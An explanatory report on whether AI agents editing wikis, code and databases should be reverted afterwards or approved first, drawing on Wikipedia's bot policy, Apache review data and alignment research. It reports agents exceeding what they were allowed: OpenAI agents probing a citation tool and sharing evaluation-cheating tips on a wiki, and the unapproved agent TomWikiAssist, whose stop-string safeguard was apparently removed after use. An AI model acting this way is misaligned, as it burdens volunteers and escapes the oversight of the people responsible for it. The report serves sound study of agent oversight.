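# Reverting AI agents' edits afterwards or approving them first: oversight of agents that change shared resources

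## How shared resources are edited, reverted and guarded

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions through tools, such as saving an edit to a web page or running a command on a server, without a person performing each step. Given a task, the model chooses an action, receives the result, and repeats this until the task ends. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for checking what agents do, notes that agents are already used in software engineering, healthcare and customer service. Unlike a chatbot, whose wrong answer has no effect until a person acts on it, an agent can put a wrong answer directly into a page, a program or a database.

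Agents often edit shared resources, which are bodies of content or data that many parties read and change. Examples include a wiki (a website whose readers can edit its pages), a code repository (the store of a program's source files and their past versions) and a database used by several teams. Wikipedia is the best-known case. *Mining the commons* (Khattar and Kostakis, 2026) describes its founding promise as a resource, pooled by volunteers, that "no single actor could own or capture". The lack of an owner complicates oversight because, unlike with a private document, the person running the agent may not suffer from its mistakes. If the agent adds a false figure, readers rely on it and volunteers track it down, while the person running the agent may notice nothing.

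Wikipedia editors banned an AI agent named Tom that had submitted and added to articles, according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. Gizmodo reports that the man behind the agent called the ban an "overreaction" and objected to the editors' attempts to stop the agent with a killswitch and find out who was operating it.

The same division of labour appears at a larger scale. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reported that the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia had found edits by OpenAI's agents, some apparently meant to turn a citation tool into a relay for fetching data from other sites. InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026) reported that most of the edits were tests in sandbox pages, which ordinary readers do not see, but several concerned the citation tool's configuration. The foundation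 complained partly about the labour, since its volunteers and security staff have to "detect and undo" what other people's agents do. A month earlier, Fortune (2026) had described how OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board for tips on cheating in evaluation tasks, which left the wiki's moderators with pages to delete.

Wikipedia managed automated editors long before anyone built AI agents on large language models. It calls any account that edits automatically a bot, which includes AI agents. Most older bots run a fixed script, such as one that replaces one text pattern with another, and anyone who can read the script can roughly predict what the bot will do. An AI agent decides case by case, so evidence about scripted bots applies only partly to agents.

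### How a wiki keeps and restores versions

On most wikis, each time someone saves a change to a page, the software adds a new version, displays it, and keeps the earlier versions in the page's history. On MozillaWiki, which runs on the same software as Wikipedia, the history records the old text, the date and time, the user, and the user's summary for each edit, according to *Help:Page history*. Deleting a page hides its history from the public without destroying it, and an administrator can restore the page.

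MeatballWiki, a wiki about how wikis and online communities work, catalogues differences in how much page history wikis keep and who can see it. The original wiki kept no history. A later version kept one backup, the copy left by the previous author, so two authors in succession could destroy a text for good. UseModWiki keeps old versions for a limited period, so an error nobody spots within that period becomes permanent. DseWiki, the German wiki that OpenAI's agents used, has a history that only certain users can see. Whether an edit is trivial or impossible to undo can therefore depend on the site, and an agent's operator cannot tell which from the edit alone.

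A revert is an edit that restores an earlier version of a page. *Research:Revert*, a reference page for people who study Wikipedia's editing data, illustrates it with three versions of a one-sentence article:

1. "This is an article"
2. "This is not an article"
3. "This is an article"

Version 2 is the bad edit, and version 3 is the revert, a new save whose text matches version 1 exactly. Version 2 remains in the history, where anyone can inspect it or restore it if the revert was a mistake.

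To revert a page by hand, an editor opens its history, selects an old version and saves it as the new one. This also removes every good edit made since. The wiki software therefore also has an "undo" link, which removes a single edit and keeps the later ones. Undo fails when later edits have changed the same passage or one close by. Someone then has to separate the good changes from the bad by hand, which can take hours, according to Wikipedia's *Help:Reverting*.

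Researchers find reverts by computing a checksum for each version, a short code that is the same for identical texts. If version 3 has the same checksum as version 1, then version 3 undid version 2. *Research:Revert* cites an estimate by Kittur and colleagues that this method catches 94% of reverts. It misses reverts that include another change, as when an editor removes a false claim and fixes a comma in the same save. It also misses partial reverts, where an editor removes only part of a bad change. Later work by Flöck and colleagues, which compared the texts, found 12% more reverts than checksums alone.

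Revert counts can also overstate how many bad edits were removed. Kiesel and colleagues, cited on the same page, attributed 9% of exact-match reverts to people reversing their own work and 11% to edit wars, in which two sides keep undoing each other. It is unclear whether those reverts removed bad edits. Revert counts are the best large record of after-the-fact correction for any shared resource, but they are only a rough measure of errors found and fixed.

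### What the revert does not reach

Suppose one editor saved version 2, with the wrong sentence, at 10:00, and another saved version 3, which corrected it, at 10:40. The time to revert, meaning the time between a bad edit and the edit that undoes it, is forty minutes. Visitors see the right sentence from 10:40 on, but the revert does nothing for those who saw the wrong one in between. One of them may have pasted it into a report, or a search engine may have copied it. MeatballWiki counts outside copies, such as those held by Google and the Internet Archive, as a safeguard because they let people recover good text that a wiki has lost, but such copies preserve bad text just as well.

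Residual harm is the harm that remains after the resource has been restored. A compensating action, which is meant to offset an action that nobody can undo, can sometimes reduce this harm. An example is sending a correction to everyone who received a wrong message. A compensating action needs to reach the people affected, but a wiki generally has no list of who read a page during those forty minutes.

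### Undoing changes in code and in databases

Programmers use much the same tools. A code repository records changes as commits, each a saved set of edits to the source files. To undo a bad commit, a programmer usually adds another that makes the opposite changes, and the record then shows both. This corrects the current files, but if a server has already run the faulty code, it doesn't undo what the code did there. And if the bad commit contained a password, everyone who copied the repository in the meantime still has it. The programmer has to change the password, which is a compensating action, not a revert.

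Databases are usually harder to revert. Many hold only the current state of each record, with no version history for users to browse, so administrators rely on periodic backups of the whole database. Restoring last night's backup removes the agent's mistake, but also every legitimate order, booking or payment entered since, unless administrators can replay those from a separate log. The restored database may then be missing an order for which the customer's card has already been charged. The backup also has to be stored somewhere the agent could not reach.

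Changes called "reversible" therefore differ widely in how much effort and disruption it takes to undo them. On a wiki, almost anyone can revert a single fresh edit in seconds. Restoring a database requires someone with special access, probably some hours of interrupted service, and a decision about whose good work to discard.

### What an approver agrees to

In this report, act-then-revert means that an action takes effect at once and is undone later if someone finds it bad. Approve-first means that an action takes effect only after someone has approved either the action itself or the task it belongs to. The difference between approving an action and approving a task matters because people who favour approval may mean either one.

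At the broadest level, the approver decides whether an operator, the person or organisation running the agent, may run agents on the resource at all. This takes little time, but the approver learns little about any particular edit. Task approval is narrower and gives permission once for a defined kind of action. English Wikipedia mainly uses task approval. Its volunteer Bot Approvals Group decides whether a bot may perform a given task, and an approved bot may then make thousands of edits that no one has individually agreed to.

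A person can also review a list of proposed changes from the agent or its operator and approve them as a batch before any are made. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, a human should similarly check by hand the list of articles a bot might affect before it adds sensitive categories to them. At the narrowest level, the software proposes a single edit and waits for a person to approve it with a click. Wikipedia treats such tools as assisted editing because the user makes each decision.

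Narrower approval gives the approver more information but takes more time. The bot policy usually limits bots to twenty edits a minute, or 1,200 an hour, unless they have explicit permission to go faster. A reviewer who spent fifteen seconds on each of those 1,200 edits would need five hours, and fifteen seconds is too short to open a source and read it. Task approval avoids this work because approvers decide only once, but they have to trust that the thousandth edit will resemble the ones they saw. A good record at one level of approval is weak evidence about another.

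### When the checking happens

Checks also differ in when they take place, and Dantas and colleagues sort the research on agents by this timing. In pre-execution checking, a person or a program examines the whole plan before the agent does anything. This can stop a harmful plan before it starts, but it requires a complete plan, and many agents choose each step only after seeing the result of the last. Runtime checking avoids this problem by examining each action just before it runs. Because it doesn't cover later steps, it can miss a series of actions that each look harmless but add up to something no one would have allowed. Post-hoc checking examines the full record once the task is over, which is useful for audits and learning from mistakes but too late to prevent harm.

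A runtime check happens during the task but before the action it checks, so an agent subject to it is working under approve-first, one action at a time. Act-then-revert combines post-hoc checking with an undo, and both can happen before the task ends. For example, a volunteer watching a wiki's list of recent changes can revert an agent's third edit while the agent is working on its tenth.

Of the 38 studies in the survey, 15 deal with checks before execution, 8 with checks at runtime and 6 with checks afterwards; the rest fit none of these categories. These counts reflect what researchers chose to study and don't indicate what works. The checks can be combined. Wikipedia bots need approval for their tasks, and any editor can still revert their edits. A company might let an agent edit documentation freely, have software block certain database commands, and ask an engineer to sign off on releases.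 People disagree about which check to rely on most for a given action.

### Where the positions part

Supporters of act-then-revert hold that most mistakes are easy to undo on a resource with a good version history, so requiring approval for every change does more harm than good. Supporters of approve-first hold that the people who would bear the harm, or someone acting for them, should agree before an agent acts, because a correction may come too late or not at all. A third position is to require approval only for actions that can't easily be undone. This requires a way to identify those actions, and alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have proposed formal measures of reversibility for this purpose.

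Much of this disagreement depends on facts, such as how soon people find errors. Reverting an error after a year restores the same text as reverting it after a minute, but a year's readers have relied on the error by then, and nobody reverts an error that nobody finds. If people revert most bad edits within minutes, act-then-revert looks strong, at least on average, but a long tail of old, unnoticed errors would count against it.

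Another factor is how much harm remains after an action is undone. When little remains, the speed of the repair is almost all that matters, but even an immediate revert may achieve very little if the action leaked a password or moved money.

Corrections may not keep pace with agents' edits. Wikipedia's volunteers learned to correct edits made by humans and a limited number of bots. An agent can produce plausible edits faster than a person can check them, and many agents can do so at once. Software can help with the checking, but even when a revert takes one click, a person or program must first recognise that the edit was bad.

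Prior approval may not catch the errors it is meant to catch. An approver who sees only a description of the task can miss a fault that appears in one edit out of a thousand, and one who is shown every edit may stop reading them. If approval lets most errors through, it delays the work for little benefit, and people will still need to find and undo the damage afterwards.

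## The case for letting agents act and reverting their mistakes

When wiki editors worked out the case for letting contributors act and reverting their mistakes, they had humans in mind. Most websites protect their content by letting only authorized accounts change it, which contributors to MeatballWiki call hard security. They prefer soft security, which leaves pages open and relies on other people to notice and repair damage, and they insist that it "is not weak security".

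Editors who practise soft security assume good faith, because people are "almost always trying to be helpful" and the occasional bad contribution "will be overwhelmed by the good". They review one another's work, forgive honest mistakes and try to keep damage within tolerable limits. Version history makes this approach less risky, because if editors can undo anything, "no damage need be permanent". They can also undo a change without knowing who made it, which helps with agents, whose operators may be hard to find.

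Wikipedia's editors follow a cycle they call "bold, revert, discuss". An editor makes an improvement without asking first. Anyone who objects reverts it, and the two talk it over on the article's discussion page before either makes the change again. A revert is meant to express disagreement, though newcomers sometimes take it as punishment. Nobody has to guess in advance which edits will be controversial. The cycle does depend on having someone to discuss the edit with, however. An agent can post a reply, but if its operator never reads the discussion and the agent remembers nothing in its next task, it may make the same edit again the next day.

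The argument for treating agents this way is that most edits are good, checking each one before it appears delays them all, and a bad one is easy to undo. A community therefore does better to let every edit through and revert the few bad ones than to hold them all for review.

Suppose an agent submits 1,000 corrections to a wiki, 20 of them wrong, and reviewers would take two days to clear the queue. If reviewers must approve the edits first, readers go two days without 980 good corrections. If the agent can act first and have its mistakes reverted, readers get the good corrections immediately, along with 20 errors that stay until someone finds them. The community gains two days' use of the good edits, and people who were reading the pages anyway do some of the checking. The total amount of checking doesn't fall much, since someone still has to look at the edits to find the bad ones. The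 trade-off is worse if 400 of the corrections are wrong, and with an unfamiliar agent nobody knows the number yet.

Delay matters more as agents get faster. According to Trunk Based Development's *Continuous Code Review*, a guide for programmers, "Humans cannot remain the first reviewer of every change" if a team accepts code at the speed AI writes it. The guide recommends having AI lead the review, so it argues against human approval of each change but not against checking changes first.

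### Limits the wiki tradition sets for itself

Supporters of soft security make an exception for changes that nobody can reverse. MeatballWiki's contributors advise delaying such a change until other people have had a chance to prevent disaster. Wikipedia's editors can undo changes to the site's policies, but according to its Be bold page, they usually discuss such changes before making them, because the existing wording may reflect a hard-won compromise that an outsider can't see.

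The approach might also fail where there is more to lose, as a disagreement on MeatballWiki shows. Jeff Gercken, who ran the wireless network in a Louisville coffee shop, had replaced its logins and content filters with a page stating the rules, and reported almost no abuse "aside from a few punkass kids". Sean Kleinjung replied that a few such people may be enough to destroy what soft security is protecting. He accepted the tradeoff in a coffee shop, where there is little to lose, but wrote that in many other situations "99% is NOT good enough".

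Soft security also needs enough defenders. MeatballWiki's *MotivationEnergyAndCommunity* says that wikis work if the community's energy "vastly outweighs" that of the people doing damage. Contributors had long assumed that vandals get bored and leave, but profit gave spammers a reason to keep going. An agent doesn't get bored either, and it can keep making the same well-meant mistake for as long as its operator pays to run it.

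### What happened when Apache used both

The volunteers who write the Apache web server, a program that delivers web pages, have used both practices on the same code. Under review-then-commit, a change enters the shared code only after other developers approve it, with at least three binding votes in favour and no veto, according to the Apache glossary reprinted in InfoQ's *A case study of Apache peer/code review processes* (2007). Under commit-then-review, a developer makes the change at once, and it comes out if others later veto it.

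Apache's developers at first voted on every change. Roy Fielding, one of the project's founders, listed the reasons for moving away from this on a slide, *Commit-then-Review 1998*: voting fragmented the main developers' time, and there was a "disjunct between reviews and working time". The new rule let trusted developers, who had permission to write to the shared code, make a change before it was reviewed if other developers were likely to agree with it. Everyone else still had to email a proposed change to the project's mailing list and wait. A trusted developer with doubts about a change could do the same, and could take silence after a set period as consent.

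*Open source software peer review practices* (Rigby, German and Storey, 2008) compared the two regimes using Apache's archived emails and code history. An extended version, *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014), added five other projects and repeated the Apache analysis with a better search, which found 1,236 more contributions. The figures below come from the later paper. Each range runs from the lowest project median to the highest.

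| Measure | Review-then-commit (six projects) | Commit-then-review (four projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first response | 2.3 to 6.5 hours | 1.9 to 4.0 hours |
| Time to last response | 23 to 46 hours | 5.6 to 19.4 hours |
| Issues discussed per review | 1 to 2 | 1 |

Rigby and colleagues found that reviews at Apache took about 37% less time under commit-then-review, controlling for the size of the change, the number of reviewers and the experience of those involved. Contributors also don't have to wait for a review, because their changes are already in the shared code. Problems had typically been there for only a few hours when someone found them, and only 2% to 3% of issues came up more than a week after the commit.

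The evidence on quality is weaker. Reviewers at Apache discussed about 26% fewer issues per review under commit-then-review. An "issue" is any point where a reviewer interrupted the quoted code with a comment, so the count includes questions and false alarms as well as defects. Fewer issues could mean that reviewers looked less closely at code that was already in, or that trusted developers made fewer mistakes than their time on the project would predict. The study has no count of the bugs missed under either policy. Apache acknowledges in its glossary that commit-then-review "may permit more bugs through" because it doesn't require review.

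It is also hard to know how many commits anyone read. Only 8% of Apache's roughly 32,000 commits drew a reply. Developers on these projects comment only when they have something to add, so the other 92% include both commits that someone read and thought fine and commits that nobody opened. One Apache developer feared that the practice would turn into "commit-then-whatever". Rigby and colleagues found some evidence against this. The number of reviews each month rose and fell with the number of commits (a correlation of 0.80), so reviewing didn't drop off in busy months.

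Prior review also left many proposed changes unanswered. About a quarter of the changes that people emailed to Apache's list got no response, as did two-thirds of those for the FreeBSD operating system. Developers told the researchers that they would rather ignore a change that didn't interest them than rush the review. Some of the ignored changes were surely bad, but good changes will also be lost when review depends on volunteers' interest.

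Apache's experience supports act-then-revert for agents less than it first appears to, because commit-then-review had two protections that an agent on a wiki may lack. One was the delay before users installed new code. According to Apache's *The Different Development Modes*, developers normally work under commit-then-review and switch to review-then-commit as a release approaches. Most bad commits were therefore in code that the public hadn't installed yet, whereas readers can see a bad wiki edit immediately. An agent's operator can add a similar delay by having the agent work on drafts or on a separate copy of the code.

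The other protection was that developers had earned their access. Apache APR's *APR Project Guidelines*, written for a related project, offer access to people who have submitted several reasonable changes, because "we can always recover from problematic committers". They still encourage developers to ask for review of large changes across many files and of changes to interfaces, which other programs depend on. Under a similar scheme, volunteers had to proofread fifty pages before getting harder work. A contributor to MeatballWiki objected that someone could do fifty flawlessly and then become "the proofreader from hell". A good record is less reassuring in an agent than in a person, because an agent can change just as abruptly without any malice, when its operator swaps the underlying model.

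### Undo for agents: the GoEX proposal

People usually check what a language model proposes, such as code or a command, before it runs. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, call this pre-facto validation and argue that it is too demanding because code is notoriously hard to understand by reading it. They prefer post-facto validation, in which the action runs and a person judges the result, and suggest that tasting a cake is likewise probably better than checking its recipe.

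Letting agents act without prior approval is acceptable only if a bad result is tolerable. One runtime, a layer of software between the agent and the services it uses, is therefore designed to undo the agent's actions. For actions that can't be undone, it uses damage confinement, which limits in advance how much harm the agent could do.

A runtime can make deleting an email reversible even when the email service offers little help. An administrator with full access to a database can restore an earlier state, but a program connected to someone's Gmail account cannot do the same for the mailbox. Patil and colleagues suggest that the runtime save a local copy of each message before deleting it. Say a user asks an assistant to clear out old newsletters. The assistant picks forty messages, and the runtime saves them to the user's computer before deleting them. If the user then notices that a message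 from the landlord is gone too and presses undo, the runtime restores it from the copy.

The deletion was reversible because the runtime had prepared for it. If the agent had deleted the messages directly, the user would have had to rely on whatever recovery options the email provider offered. The preparation uses storage and leaves a second set of private messages to protect. It also doesn't help a user who doesn't notice the mistake. Judging an action by its outcome is easy when the outcome is visible, but a mailbox missing one important message looks much like a tidy one. Showing the user a list of the forty messages beforehand might have made the mistake easier to spot.

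For other services, the runtime looks up the reverse of each action in a table. If the table has no entry, the runtime prompts the language model to write one. This can be hard to get right. For example, the command to undo sending a message on Slack, a workplace chat service, must specify how many messages to delete. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that the model's answer isn't guaranteed to be correct. They aim to let the model be "wrong at most once", after which the table records that the undo failed. Even one failed undo could be ruinous for a set of customer records, though it would matter little for a chat message. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions in it.

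With databases, the user chooses between two kinds of undo. In the first, the model writes an operation that reverses the original one, and the runtime tests the pair on a small mock database. Other people can keep working, but the undo may not work correctly. In the second, the runtime makes the change but leaves it uncommitted until the user accepts it or rolls it back. The database guarantees this undo, but service is slower. The second kind is a form of approving first, because the change takes effect only when the user agrees. Unlike in ordinary approval, though, the user sees the result and not just a proposal. This keeps much of what Patil and colleagues want from post-facto validation without exposing anyone else to the mistake.

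Damage confinement works mainly through permissions. A user might accept a pizza going to the wrong address but not want the agent to have access to a bank account. The runtime searches the user's request for the name of a service and unlocks only that service, so a request to send a Slack message doesn't unlock the bank account. A user can also let the agent read emails but not send them.

Neither safeguard deals with the paper's opening example, in which a user asks an assistant to email the boss and it sends a sensitive message to the wrong person. An email can be unsent only within a short window, and permissions don't help because the task requires the agent to send email. The user could send an apology as a compensating action, but the stranger has still read the message. A preview showing the recipient's name would have worked. Patil and colleagues propose something similar in their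 discussion, asking services to offer "dry runs" that let users inspect and approve an action's effects before they become final. They also concede that for some work, such as an audit report, it may be better to check the process than the product. The paper describes a design and working software, but has no experiment testing whether people judge outcomes more accurately than proposals.

### Christiano's low-stakes argument

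Reverting an edit repairs the resource but doesn't change the agent, which can make the same mistake again. In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered what happens if overseers can also correct the system itself. He was defining a research problem, not recommending a way to run agents, but his reasoning is the most careful account available of when later correction is enough.

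A situation is low-stakes, in Christiano's definition, if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". Imagine a system that makes a long series of such decisions while its overseers watch the results and regularly retrain it on them. When it meets something unfamiliar it will do badly for a while, until the training catches up. Each mistake costs little, so the whole period of adjustment costs little, and nobody has to foresee every difficult case before the system starts work. The argument needs the following to be true:

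1. No single decision, and no handful of decisions, can do much harm.
2. Overseers can gather new data and retrain the system before its mistakes add up to something serious.
3. In the meantime the system can't corrupt its own training or take control from the people who would correct it.
4. Overseers can tell good decisions from bad ones. Christiano doesn't take this for granted: finding a good standard to train on is the problem the low-stakes setting is meant to isolate.
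5. Training on that standard actually changes the system's behaviour. Mathematicians can prove this for some simple learning problems, and Christiano argues informally that it should roughly hold for neural networks too.

In Christiano's formula, the aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always acted as intended, within a constant multiple of ρk√T. Here ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause if the system behaves well afterwards, k is the number of decisions made before retraining catches up, and T is the total number of decisions. If ρ is 1, k is 10 and the constant is 1, the limit is 1,000 after 10,000 decisions, or 0.1 per decision. After a million decisions it is 10,000, or 0.01 per decision. The limit keeps growing, but more and more slowly, so the average loss per decision becomes negligible if the system runs for long enough.

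The important quantity is ρk, the damage the system can do before anyone retrains it. If ρk is large compared with everything at stake, the formula is no reason to feel safe. An agent that corrects spelling on a wiki has a small ρ. If the same agent is also allowed to delete a company's only copy of its customer database, ρ becomes enormous, however well the agent has behaved so far.

On shared resources, k can be a problem even when ρ is small. The volunteers who find an agent's mistakes usually can't retrain it, and the operator who could change the model or its instructions may not be paying attention. Volunteers can revert the same error fifty times without the agent improving. Their only quick remedy is to block the account, as Wikipedia's editors did with Tom, but that also stops any useful work the agent was doing.

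Christiano deliberately excludes catastrophes from the low-stakes argument and treats them as the other half of the alignment problem. In a catastrophe, a system does something abrupt and irreversible, such as seizing control of resources, before anyone can respond. For the same reason, the argument doesn't support act-then-revert for the milder irreversible acts of everyday agents, such as publishing a password or paying the wrong person, if the secrets or sums involved are large.

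Slow damage is a harder problem because it can happen even when every decision really is minor. Christiano describes a world so full of safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days, and warns that it could still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand". Suppose an agent shortens a wiki's articles about medicines and tends to drop the caveats about side effects. Each edit makes an article easier to read, and no volunteer sees a reason to revert it. After a thousand edits, the wiki makes medicines look safer than the evidence supports. Retraining could make this worse if the operator counts every surviving edit as a success, because the agent would then learn to drop more caveats.

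A person approving the edits one at a time could miss the pattern too. To see it, someone would have to compare a few hundred edits and check what they had removed. By then other people would have rewritten many of the same passages, so volunteers would have to put the caveats back by hand.

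## The case for approval before an agent acts

English Wikipedia's editors follow "bold, revert, discuss" with one another, so a person can correct an article without asking anyone. But since 2004, someone who wants a program to make the same correction in a thousand articles has had to ask the Bot Approvals Group, in one form or another, first. This is the best-developed working example of requiring approval before agents change a shared resource. Wiki edits are about as easy to undo as anything an agent does, so if approval is worth having there, the reason can't only be that some actions are irreversible.

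Wikipedia's bot policy holds bots to a higher standard than people because bots can edit far faster, each of their edits gets less scrutiny, and they may cause severe disruption if they malfunction or are misused.

These reasons reinforce one another. A person who misunderstands a style rule might spoil twenty articles in an evening before another editor objects. A bot programmed with the same mistake and making twenty edits a minute would spoil 9,600 while its operator slept for eight hours. Each edit takes seconds to revert, but reverting all of them requires another program or many evenings of volunteer work, and by then people will have changed some of the same passages.

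The low scrutiny of approved bots is partly deliberate. Wikipedia gives an approved bot's account a flag, and the list of recent changes then hides its edits by default so that thousands of routine edits don't crowd out the ones patrollers want to see. Editors watch an approved bot less closely because someone examined it beforehand. A careless approval can therefore be worse than none, because fewer people will be checking the faulty bot's edits.

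Even harmless edits take time to review. Bots usually may not make purely cosmetic changes, which alter a page's underlying text without affecting what readers see, partly because such edits "are not worth the time spent reviewing them". Reverting one creates another cosmetic edit to review, so only a decision made before the bot acts can save reviewers that time.

### From request to revocation

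An operator first files a public request that describes precisely what the bot will do, whether it will run unsupervised, and how often and how fast it will run. The operator should be an editor in good standing with experience in the proposed kind of work. The bot must be harmless and useful, explain its edits properly, and avoid wasting the site's resources.

The operator must also show that editors want the task done, usually by linking to a discussion. A bot can work perfectly while doing a job editors don't want, and later review handles such cases badly because there may be no individual mistake to find. Agreement among a few people on a quiet discussion page is weak evidence of consensus, and has often led to controversy once other editors heard about it.

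Next, a member of the Bot Approvals Group typically allows a short trial. The operator checks the bot's edits and repairs any mistakes, while other editors comment on the results. If problems appear, the group can extend the trial. The trial applies the approach of acting first and reverting mistakes later on a small scale, and it lets approvers see actual edits to articles rather than only a written description. The group then approves or declines the task. It can skip the trial for simple, uncontroversial work by a trusted operator, and it can quickly turn down the kinds of requests it commonly declines.

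The bot policy quotes an editor called Headbomb, who compares approval to a driving licence. A licence doesn't entitle anyone to speed, and driving without one can get a person into trouble "even if your driving skills are fine".

After approval, the operator must repair any damage the bot causes and answer other editors' questions. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) describes how editors enforce this. Anyone can raise a concern with the operator, the group can revoke the approval of an operator who doesn't respond, and any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its approved task. Approval also lapses if both the bot and its operator are inactive for two years.

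The best argument for approval on a wiki may be that it makes the operator accountable before the agent starts work. Volunteers know who the operator is, the operator has agreed to clean up after the agent, and the group can withdraw the approval, which the operator wants to keep. When agents act first and are reverted later, volunteers can spend hours cleaning up after an agent whose operator never notices.

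The group approves tasks rather than individual edits, so editors still have to revert an approved bot's bad edits. To make that possible, bots on trial and approved bots doing all but the most urgent work must run at a rate that "permits review of their edits when necessary".

Approval in advance depends on the task staying the same. Operators can make small fixes freely, but larger changes call for discussion, and a new task usually needs its own request. Geiger and Halfaker mention a dispute on German Wikipedia over a developer who had taken a bot beyond its approved task. With a script, such a change is fairly clear. An AI agent's operator, however, can replace the underlying model by changing one line of settings. This looks like a small fix but could affect every edit the agent makes, so a cautious approver would ask for a new trial.

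### Stricter rules for riskier work

How much permission an operator needs depends on the work.

| Work | What the operator needs |
|---|---|
| A few slow test edits in a sandbox | No approval |
| Edits confined to the operator's own user pages | No approval, unless they are disruptive |
| A routine task in articles | A request, usually a trial, and approval |
| Changes that depend on context, such as correcting spelling | Human supervision, with rare exceptions |
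| Large-scale creation of articles or other pages for readers | Approval, preferably after wide consultation |
| Actions that require an administrator's powers | An operator who is already an administrator, community agreement to the task, and a technical review |

Bots should also do work that can wait, such as renaming categories, more slowly than urgent work such as reverting vandalism, even within the usual limit of twenty edits a minute. A lower speed makes later correction easier. If an editor notices a fault after an hour, a bot making five edits a minute has spread it to 300 pages, and one making twenty has spread it to 1,200.

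The rule on context matters most for AI agents. It stops programs from correcting spelling because a misspelling in a quotation from an old letter should stay, and so should an unusual surname. The bot policy allows two kinds of exception, both of which also need consensus. The operator can show that the bot will make no wrong changes, for example by listing every change in advance, or the community can accept a known error rate, as it has for bots that revert vandalism.

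Nearly everything that makes an AI agent more useful than a script depends on context, so this rule would cover most of its work. An operator could still try to qualify by listing proposed changes for people to approve as a batch, or by running several hundred edits under supervision so the community could decide whether the error rate is acceptable. That rate would hold only while the model and the kind of article stayed roughly the same.

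The community never defined large-scale page creation, though nobody opposed a suggestion of "anything more than 25 or 50". Operators can create pages in small batches, or put them in a project's working area until human editors have reviewed each one and moved it to where readers will find it. Operators need approval for either method, but the second may win more support. Holding pages for review resembles the delay before Apache's users installed new code.

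Bots with administrator rights face the strictest approval process because they can delete pages and block accounts, which gives them "much more destructive potential". Before an operator files a request for such a bot, the wider community must agree to the task in a prominent forum. The operator must show the code to any administrator or group member who asks, and should test the bot without administrator rights where practical. If the bot misbehaves, the operator must shut it down at once.

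Other administrators can restore a deleted page or lift a block, so these actions are technically reversible. The rules for them are stricter because they are disruptive while they last and few people can undo them. A newcomer wrongly blocked by a bot may also never return to find the block lifted.

### Addbot's 146,614 removals

Approval doesn't have to be slow. Geiger and Halfaker describe Addbot, a bot that in 2013 removed the links from English Wikipedia's articles to their counterparts in other languages. Editors had long kept these links as hidden text in each article. The page on Japan, for example, contained a link to the French page on "Japon". Dozens of bots kept the links up to date. The hidden links became redundant when Wikidata, a central database shared by all the language editions, began to store the same links.

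Addbot's operator, Adam Shoreland, worked for Wikimedia Deutschland, the German organisation that supports Wikipedia. On 14 February 2013 Shoreland asked the Bot Approvals Group for permission to remove the redundant links, the 32nd task requested for that account. The request explained the method:

1. Check whether Wikidata includes the article.
2. If it does, retrieve the links that Wikidata lists for it.
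3. Remove those links from the article's text.

Members of the group discussed the request and approved a full run within two days. Shoreland also obtained approval from Wikidata's community and from other language editions, and a global approval for wikis too small to have their own approval process. Everyone could see on a central page where and when the bot would run.

Between 5 and 25 March, Addbot removed 146,614 contributions that other bots had made to English Wikipedia, an average of about five a minute. At fifteen seconds each, a reviewer would have needed about 611 hours to check them all. The work finished as planned, with no major objections. Anyone who saw only the edit data might have thought that one bot was destroying years of work by the others. Geiger and Halfaker open with a mock news story that describes it this way, to criticize research that treats reverts between bots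 as fights.

The task suited advance approval unusually well. An approver could understand the whole rule in a few minutes, and it applied the same way to every article. The bot removed a link only after finding it in Wikidata, so the information survived there if something went wrong. The operator also had a long record.

It is less clear what the two days of discussion contributed, since such a careful plan might have worked without approval. The discussion probably helped by letting the people running the other bots find out why their links were disappearing. Without that notice, some of them might reasonably have set their bots to put the links back.

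An AI agent whose task is to improve articles about medicine gives approvers much less information. No fixed rule determines its edits, so they can't check one in advance, and a trial of fifty edits would show them only how it handled those fifty.

### TomWikiAssist, the agent that didn't ask

An AI agent named Tom edited Wikipedia as TomWikiAssist without any approval. Its operator, Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of a financial modelling company, told it to contribute to articles it found interesting, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026). Tom wrote new articles titled Long Bets, Constitutional AI and Scalable Oversight, and edited others.

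The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* gives the most detail on what followed. The agent's account began editing in the first week of March 2026, though the agent claimed on its blog that it had been at work for weeks. The Long Bets article was a summary good enough to pass a casual check but not an expert's. On 6 March, volunteers who review new articles recognised that a language model had written it and flagged it.

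When an editor contacted the agent, it replied that it was an AI agent built on Anthropic's model Claude, and it added a notice saying so to its user page. Another editor then posted a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude and makes it stop, and the agent went quiet. Ilyas Lebleu, a volunteer who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the account under the rule against unapproved bots, ForkLog reported.

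Less than a week later Lebleu returned to the account's discussion page, which blocked users can normally still edit, and asked what the agent had been for. It answered at length and named its supposed operator. An editor posted the stop string again, this time without effect. Another look at the agent's public code suggested its operator had changed the code in the meantime. The agent then posted a complaint accusing an editor of incivility and harassment, and Wikipedia's editors blocked it from the discussion page too.

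Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) quotes a 12 March blog post in which the agent accepted the block as fair because it had been editing at scale without asking for approval. Its complaints were about the questioning and the stop string. These posts are weak evidence of how an agent behaves when left alone, since Jacobs admitted he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience.

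Jacobs called the ban an overreaction, and his objection has some force. He had sent the agent to Wikipedia because important material was missing and the agent "could probably do a decent job of adding it". The agent wrote that its edits were accurate and cited sources, and The Wikipedian found that it had caused far more drama on its discussion page than damage to the encyclopedia. People who favor reverting edits afterwards could reasonably ask why editors didn't just keep the good articles and remove the rest.

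Headbomb's licence comparison partly answers this. Nobody could know those articles were good until someone had checked every source, and Jacobs had left that work to strangers. A request for approval would have let editors decide whether to take it on. They would also have known from the start who was responsible for the agent, instead of trying to find out from the agent.

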